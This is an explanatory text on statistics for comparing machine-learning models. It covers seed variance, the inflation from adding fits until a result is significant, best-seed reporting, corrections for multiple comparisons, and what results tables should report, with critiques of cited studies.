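*When +1% Is Not Enough* proposes a protocol to prevent false claims when only a few runs are feasible. The protocol trains the old and new versions with the same three seeds and calculates the three differences in accuracy. It allows a claim of improvement only if a bootstrap interval lies above zero and a sign-flip test gives p below 0.05.

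In six experiments with small changes to image and text classifiers, the protocol found no significant improvements, and it could not have found any, because a sign-flip test on three pairs can't give an exact p-value below 0.25. Welch's test on three runs of each version found two, both for classifying news headlines, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.003. Despite the protocol's limit, the paper takes this difference as a sign that Welch's test is too optimistic.

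According to the paper, the protocol can detect moderate effects with five or more seeds, but it needs at least six, as the sign test does. The two experiments with no true improvement don't show how often the protocol gives false positives, because they compared identical runs with identical seeds and every difference was exactly zero. Calling every result "not significant" would prevent false claims, but it wouldn't distinguish a useful change from a useless one.

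Information from the training runs might also make the comparison more precise. In *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, Huang (2026) trained each of three image classifiers 50 times on each of three datasets. If runs with a low validation loss a third of the way through training tend to finish with a high accuracy, part of the spread in final accuracy is predictable. Huang subtracted that part within each model and used the remaining spread to calculate the interval for the difference between models.

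With 50 runs per model, this narrowed eight of nine intervals, by 1.9% to 8.8%. With ten runs, it widened all nine, because ten runs are too few to estimate how the early loss relates to the final score. Searching hundreds of logged quantities for the best predictor increased the variance in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

Even in the best case, the adjustment narrows the interval by 8.8%, which is equivalent to adding only about ten runs to the original 50. Even that gain is doubtful, because Huang adjusts only the standard error and leaves the difference between the raw means unchanged. Predicting some of the spread in 50 raw scores from an early log does not make their mean less uncertain.

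To gain precision, the researcher would have to correct the mean itself. If the 50 runs had a better early loss than usual, their average accuracy is probably a little too high. Correcting it requires knowing the usual early loss, which the researcher could perhaps estimate from many extra runs stopped a third of the way through. Huang acknowledges that a stronger guarantee would require knowing the average of the logged quantity or estimating it separately.

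Huang checked the method by comparing random halves of each model's 50 runs. False positives averaged 5.2% after the adjustment and 4.9% before it, but reached 7.1% for one model. The adjustments were mostly small, so an interval that was slightly too narrow would be hard to notice in this check.

### Adding fits until the result is significant

Running eight more fits after getting p = 0.064 from the first eight, then testing all 16 together, makes a false positive more likely, even though more data normally improves an estimate. This is because the researcher would have stopped if the first result had been significant, so a difference due to chance is tested again only if it misses significance the first time. *Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science* notes that reviewers often ask for more data when p is 0.07, but almost never when it is 0.03.

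Suppose A and B are equally good, and the first eight fits produced a chance lead with p = 0.064. That lead remains in the combined data, so a modest lead in the same direction in the next eight fits is enough to make the combined result significant. The probability that the combined result will be significant is about 18%, far above the 5% false-positive rate set by the threshold.

The overall false-positive rate grows with the number of checks. The table applies when the batches of fits are equal in size, the threshold is 0.05 at every check, and there are enough fits for the normal approximation to hold.

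| Checks | Probability of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

*A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* simulated an extreme version of adding data until a result is significant, starting with six cases and testing again after each new one up to 30. Each test was valid on its own, but the overall false-positive rate rose well above 5%. *Big little lies* points out that a researcher with no limit on the data is certain to get a significant result eventually. It also cites a survey in which 15.6% of respondents admitted to stopping data collection this way.

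The simplest protection is to choose the number of fits in advance. The plan file for *Memory or a Clock?*, written before the first run, set the design and a rule that determined all 30 seeds. Pilot fits should also stay out of the final test. Knopov and Shvai warn that reusing them makes the number of fits depend on the data, so the researcher would have to show separately that false positives are still controlled.

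A researcher who wants the option of stopping early can plan two checks after equal batches of fits, using a p-value threshold of about 0.029 at each to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The researcher can also stop when the interval is narrow enough, regardless of the lead. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) describes simulations of up to 1,500 tosses of a fair coin with repeated checks. The false-alarm rate rose towards 100% under ordinary significance testing, while a rule based on precision gave no false alarms.

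Some tests let the researcher check the result after every fit. They work like a series of bets against the hypothesis of no difference, starting with one unit. If the hypothesis is true, every bet is fair, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can stop and declare a difference when the total reaches 20. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) found that the total reached 20 units in 4.2% of 10,000 simulated series of up to 500 fair coin tosses.

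The bets have to follow rules set in advance. A version that used the best-fitting alternative at each step gave false positives 22.5% of the time. Badly chosen bets can also lose money when there is a real difference. In one simulation, a coin landed heads 55% of the time but the bets assumed 80%, and the evidence increasingly favoured the false conclusion that the coin was fair. With only a few compute-heavy fits of each procedure, planning one or two checks is usually more practical.

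## Published practice, seed selection and many comparisons

Testing after every batch of fits makes a significant result more likely to occur by chance. Reporting only the best of a fixed number of fits can create the same problem. In the eight-fit example, procedure A averaged 0.845 and procedure B averaged 0.841, but B's best fit scored 0.846. Researchers introducing B could compare that 0.846 with A's average and report an improvement.

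### How much the best seed adds

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured the effect of seed selection across 2,047 public data sets, half of which had fewer than about 1,900 rows. In one experiment, reporting the best of ten seeds instead of their mean raised AUC by 0.045 on average. In another, with 5 to 100 seeds, random forests gained between 0.012 and 0.026, while logistic regression gained nothing because it produces the same model with every seed.

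The table compares the random forest results with those expected from a normal distribution. The second column shows how many between-fit standard deviations the best of several fits lies above the mean, on average.

| Seeds tried | Best minus mean, in standard deviations | Best minus mean if the standard deviation is 0.004 | Roth's random forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.005 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.006 | 0.016 |
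| 25 | 1.97 | 0.008 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.009 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.010 | 0.026 |

The last column divided by the second is 0.010 to 0.011 in every row, which is consistent with the forests' AUCs having an average standard deviation of about 0.01. Going from 5 seeds to 100 takes 20 times as many fits but only about doubles the inflation. With a standard deviation of 0.004, picking the best of five seeds already raises the AUC by more than A's lead over B.

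The number of seeds doesn't explain why the first experiment gave 0.045, since the forests gained only 0.016 with the same ten seeds. A gain of 0.045 implies a standard deviation of about 0.029, almost three times that of the forests. Roth gives no reason for the gap. A less stable algorithm, such as a single decision tree, could produce it, and so could redrawing the split with each seed. The split can't have been redrawn in the second experiment, because logistic regression's AUC would then have changed as well.

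A mismatched baseline could also account for part of the 0.045. Two of Roth's other experiments show a "selection" effect even with only one candidate, −0.021 for model settings and +0.013 for algorithms. A single candidate leaves nothing to select, so the two workflows in each comparison must have differed in some other way. The 0.016 is the safer figure to use for a random forest on a fixed split.

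Even 0.016 may be high for a typical data set, because a minority of data sets with very unstable scores may have pulled the average up. In a separate check, the median standard deviation of random forests across seeds was 0.0027, which would make the best of ten seeds only about 0.004 better than the mean. In the same check, changing the seed reversed the ranking of two algorithms 10.4% of the time.

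The inflation also depends on the amount of data. For the best of ten seeds, it fell from 0.137 with 50 rows to 0.059 with 2,000 and 0.007 with 5,000. Roth concludes that seed inflation vanishes by 5,000 rows, but the last drop is suspiciously steep. If the inflation were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rows, as Roth's theory predicts, it would still be about 0.037 at 5,000. The figures for larger samples come from fewer data sets, which may have had more stable scores. Picking the best seed could still inflate scores on a large data set with few positives, like the chest X-rays with only 42 hernias.

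Taking the best of ten seeds for both procedures is fairer than for only one, but it favours the more variable procedure. If A and B have the same expected AUC and standard deviations across seeds of 0.003 and 0.010, B's best of ten will be about 0.011 higher than A's on average.

### Seeds and architectures in probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input. The team compared the effect of the seed with the effect of the probe's architecture, or design. For a wider check, they trained several architectures on public classification tasks, with 100 seeds for each combination of architecture and task.

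The best seed, chosen by its test AUROC, beat the median seed by 0.011 on average. The best architecture had an AUROC of 0.933 and the worst, a linear probe, had 0.824, a gap of 0.109. Kramár and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritize finding a good architecture over trying many seeds.

Much of that gap exists because the group trained its linear probe badly, using settings it had chosen for much larger probes. On the median task, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.814, while logistic regression, also a linear method, had reached 0.944 in earlier work. The best architectures reached 0.975, so their lead over a properly trained linear method was about 0.03. Comparing two procedures at a learning rate that suits only one of them creates the same problem.

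The choice of seed also matters much more when the competing architectures are close. With their median seeds, the top architecture scored 0.933 and two architectures found by AlphaEvolve, an automated search program, scored 0.930. The best seed raised the score by 0.007 over the median for the top architecture and by 0.012 for the other two, so comparing best seeds would reverse the order, at about 0.940 against 0.942.

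For the cyberattack probes, the group chose seeds more carefully, by lowest error on validation data. On average, the chosen seed's weighted error rate on the test data was 0.008 lower than the median seed's. Choosing on the test data itself would have lowered it by about 0.021, making the reported gain well over twice as large. For one architecture, the seed chosen on validation data did slightly worse on the test data than the median seed.

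Choosing a seed on validation data is legitimate if it counts as part of the training procedure and every competitor gets the same number of seeds. Kramár and colleagues compared their probes on that basis. They resampled the 100 seeds of each architecture, picked the best by validation error each time, and counted how often one architecture's pick beat the other's on the test data. Their chosen architecture beat an older one, the attention probe, in more than 99% of the resamples, but beat the AlphaEvolve architecture in only 51%. They did not resample the test cases, so these percentages don't show how the comparison would turn out on new requests.

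### Whether a contest winner would win again

Many contests also rank training methods after fitting each one only once. Bosma and colleagues estimated how much this matters in PI-CAI, a contest for detecting prostate cancer on MRI scans. Its ranking score is the mean of the AUC for deciding which patients have cancer and the average precision for locating individual tumours.

When the group retrained its own prostate detector, the ranking score had a standard deviation of 0.013. The score varied more than the AUC alone because the average precision was less stable, with a standard deviation of 0.027. The group then simulated retraining every entry in the contest many times, assuming each would vary as much as its own detector. The leader came first again in only 38% of the simulations.

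If one entry is 0.01 ahead of another and both have a standard deviation of 0.013, the leader will stay ahead about 71% of the time when both teams retrain. If several rivals are that close, the leader is much less likely to stay ahead of all of them.

The estimate depends on a standard deviation from seven fits of one team's method, and other entries' scores may vary more or less. It may also favor the leader, because the simulation uses each entry's contest score as its average over many fits. The winning score is more likely than the others to include good luck, so the leader's true average is probably lower than its contest score.

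The 38% matters to researchers who plan to build on the winning method, but not to a hospital that will use the winning model as it is.

### The smallest gap worth believing

If a paper gives only one score per method, a reader can still compare the gap with noise measured elsewhere. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calculates thresholds for this purpose. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into many components, of which only a few are active at once. Chanin ran each benchmark five times on the same autoencoder, with a new seed each time, and calculated the standard deviation s of the five scores. The smallest reliable gap between two single scores is then:

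gap = t × s × √2 = 2.776 × 1.414 × s ≈ 3.93s

The √2 accounts for noise in both scores, and 2.776 is the cut-off for t at the 0.05 level with four degrees of freedom, since there are five scores.

The thresholds differ widely between benchmarks. One benchmark measures the accuracy of simple classifiers that can use only five of the autoencoder's components. Its standard deviation was 0.002, so two autoencoders' scores have to differ by 0.008 to meet the threshold. Another measures how well switching off 500 components removes a bias from a classifier. Its standard deviation was 0.022, and its threshold is 0.086.

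The same formula works for AUC. Procedure A's first five fits had a standard deviation of 0.0045. If B varies as much as A, two single fits would have to differ by about 0.018 to reach the threshold. The original lead of 0.004 was less than a quarter of that, although a gap below the threshold can still be real.

For averages over S seeds, √2 becomes √(2/S) and t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. Chanin reports about 1.6s for three seeds and 1.0s for five, but the formula gives 2.27s and 1.46s. Anyone who uses the published multipliers will accept gaps that are too small.

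These thresholds cover only evaluation noise, because the autoencoder never changed. To study training noise, Chanin trained four variants of one type of autoencoder with three seeds each. The variants differed by clearly more than chance on only seven of 34 measures. On nine others, each seed gave a different best variant, so a researcher who trained each variant only once could have concluded that any of three variants was best.

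### Training noise and item noise

Researchers disagree about whether training or the choice of test items adds more noise. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a team trained language models to reason in Greek and saw almost no change in accuracy. Suspecting the training data, the team built five more datasets over several weeks, but none of them helped.

The team then retrained one configuration with three seeds. The scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. The range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or training method the team had been trying to explain. The team calculated that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would have taken about 11 seeds per method, more than it had the resources to run.

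The team compares this spread with the margin of ±3.4 points for a test of 1,000 questions and concludes that training noise is about twice as large. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, as such figures usually are, the standard deviation is about 1.7 points, and training noise would be about 2.5 times as large.

Knopov and Shvai's 25 fits of a sentence classifier showed the opposite, with the choice of sentences mattering nearly twice as much as refitting.

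Both results can be right because the systems behaved differently. One of the three Greek runs partly failed, leaving out the requested answer line in 41% of its replies, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. The other two runs' scores differed by only 0.2 points. Three seeds are too few to estimate how often such failures happen, so the 4.4-point figure is very uncertain. The sentence classifier had a simpler task, and its fits varied much less.

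The spread across seeds measures how much the score varies when the model is retrained, and the item margin measures how much a finished model's score would vary with other test questions. A claim about how a training method performs on new cases needs to account for both.

The seed controls different things in different papers. In the Greek study, the seed changed the initial values of the added weights and the order of the training data. In Chanin's first experiment, it changed only the evaluation. In the lie-detection experiments with nested fits, one seed controlled the data and another controlled the probe. A "mean over five seeds" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper explains what the seed changed.

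### Testing many differences at once

Suppose a researcher tries 20 useless changes to procedure A and tests each one at a threshold of 0.05. Each test then has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Tests in one paper are rarely independent. If the researcher compares all 20 changes with the same eight fits of A, and those fits happened to score low, many of the changes will look like improvements. Reusing the same fits lowers the chance of getting any false positives, but when they do occur, there are likely to be several.

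The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, to count as significant. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, 20 × 0.0025 = 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

The Holm correction gives the same protection and is less strict. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with 0.05 divided by the number of tests minus one, and so on. The researcher stops at the first p-value above its limit and counts that comparison and all later ones as not significant.

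In the table, the researcher compares five procedures with A. The p-value for B comes from the eight-fit example, and the others are made up.

| Compared with A | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes, with both |
| D | 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | With Holm only |
| E | 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | No |
| F | 0.035 | 0.01 | 0.025 | No |
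| B | 0.064 | 0.01 | 0.05 | No |

Four of the five p-values are below 0.05, but only one passes Bonferroni and two pass Holm. Holm's looser limits still control false positives. Suppose, for example, that three of the five procedures are really no different from A. When the method reaches the first of these three, it has passed at most two others, so the limit is at most 0.05/3. A false positive therefore requires at least one of their three p-values to be below 0.05/3, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

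Roth ran about 30 experiments and used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. With five comparisons, the correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/5, and so on. It finds the largest p-value that is below its threshold, then accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. In the table, it would accept C, D, E and F, because the fourth smallest p-value, 0.035, is below 4 × 0.05/5 = 0.04. This correction is suitable for choosing ideas to study further, but Holm is safer if a paper's conclusion depends on one particular comparison.

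Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of fits needed. For a true difference of one standard deviation and 80% power, the sample-size formula gives 16 fits per procedure at a threshold of 0.05 and 30 at 0.0025, the Bonferroni threshold for 20 tests. An exact permutation test with five fits per procedure can't reach that lower threshold, because its smallest possible p-value is about 0.008.

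The number of tests should include every comparison the researcher tried and would have reported if it had worked, even if only the performance measure changed. Roth compared logistic regression with random forests on 100 data sets using six measures, including AUC and accuracy. On 31% of the data sets, the winner depended on the measure. A researcher who picks one of six measures after seeing the results has made six comparisons, even if the paper shows only one.

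A single main comparison named before the experiment needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Another option is to repeat the promising comparisons with new fits. Roth did something similar by splitting the data sets into two halves, using one to form hypotheses and the other to check them. The gain from the best of ten seeds was 0.046 in the first half and 0.044 in the second. This agreement makes a chance finding very unlikely, but it can't rule out a design flaw that both halves share.

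### What a results table should show

The eight-fit comparison of A and B could appear in a paper like this:

| Procedure | Fits (failed) | Mean AUC | Standard deviation between fits | Lowest and highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 (0) | 0.845 | 0.0043 | 0.839, 0.851 |
| B | 8 (0) | 0.841 | 0.0036 | 0.836, 0.846 |
| A minus B | | 0.004 (95% interval −0.0003 to 0.0083) | | Welch's test, p = 0.064 |

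The last row matters most because it answers the experiment's question. Many tables give each method's mean and "±" value and leave readers to judge the difference by eye. If a table uses "±", its caption should define what the number measures.

A reader should also be able to find the following in the caption or the text next to it:

- **What changed between fits.** In this example, it was the seed, with one split and one tuning search per procedure.
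- **The test cases.** The numbers of positives and negatives matter more than the total. The paper should also say how it kept related cases together. On a set of advertising data, Roth found that AUC for predicting clicks was 0.01 higher when the same advertisement could appear in both the training and test sets.
- **Any selection.** If the table shows the best seed, the reader needs to know how many seeds the researchers tried and whether they chose it on validation or test data. The main results table of Kramár and colleagues, for example, shows one seed per probe, chosen from 100 on validation data.
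- **The tuning budget** for each procedure, including the baseline.
- **The number of comparisons**, including any that the paper leaves out, and the correction used.

Intervals based on cross-validation folds can be especially unreliable. Roth calculated 95% intervals from five folds on about 1,800 data sets and checked whether they contained the AUC measured on a separate half of the data. Only 55% did, though even a perfect interval would have contained it only about 83% of the time, because the AUC used for checking is noisy too. In a second comparison, Nadeau and Bengio's correction raised the share of intervals that contained the AUC from about 60% to 76%.

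The researchers should also publish the AUC of every fit, in a supplement if necessary. With the 16 scores from this example, a reader could check for outliers, run a different test or use another equivalence margin. Someone planning a similar experiment could use them to estimate how many fits to run.
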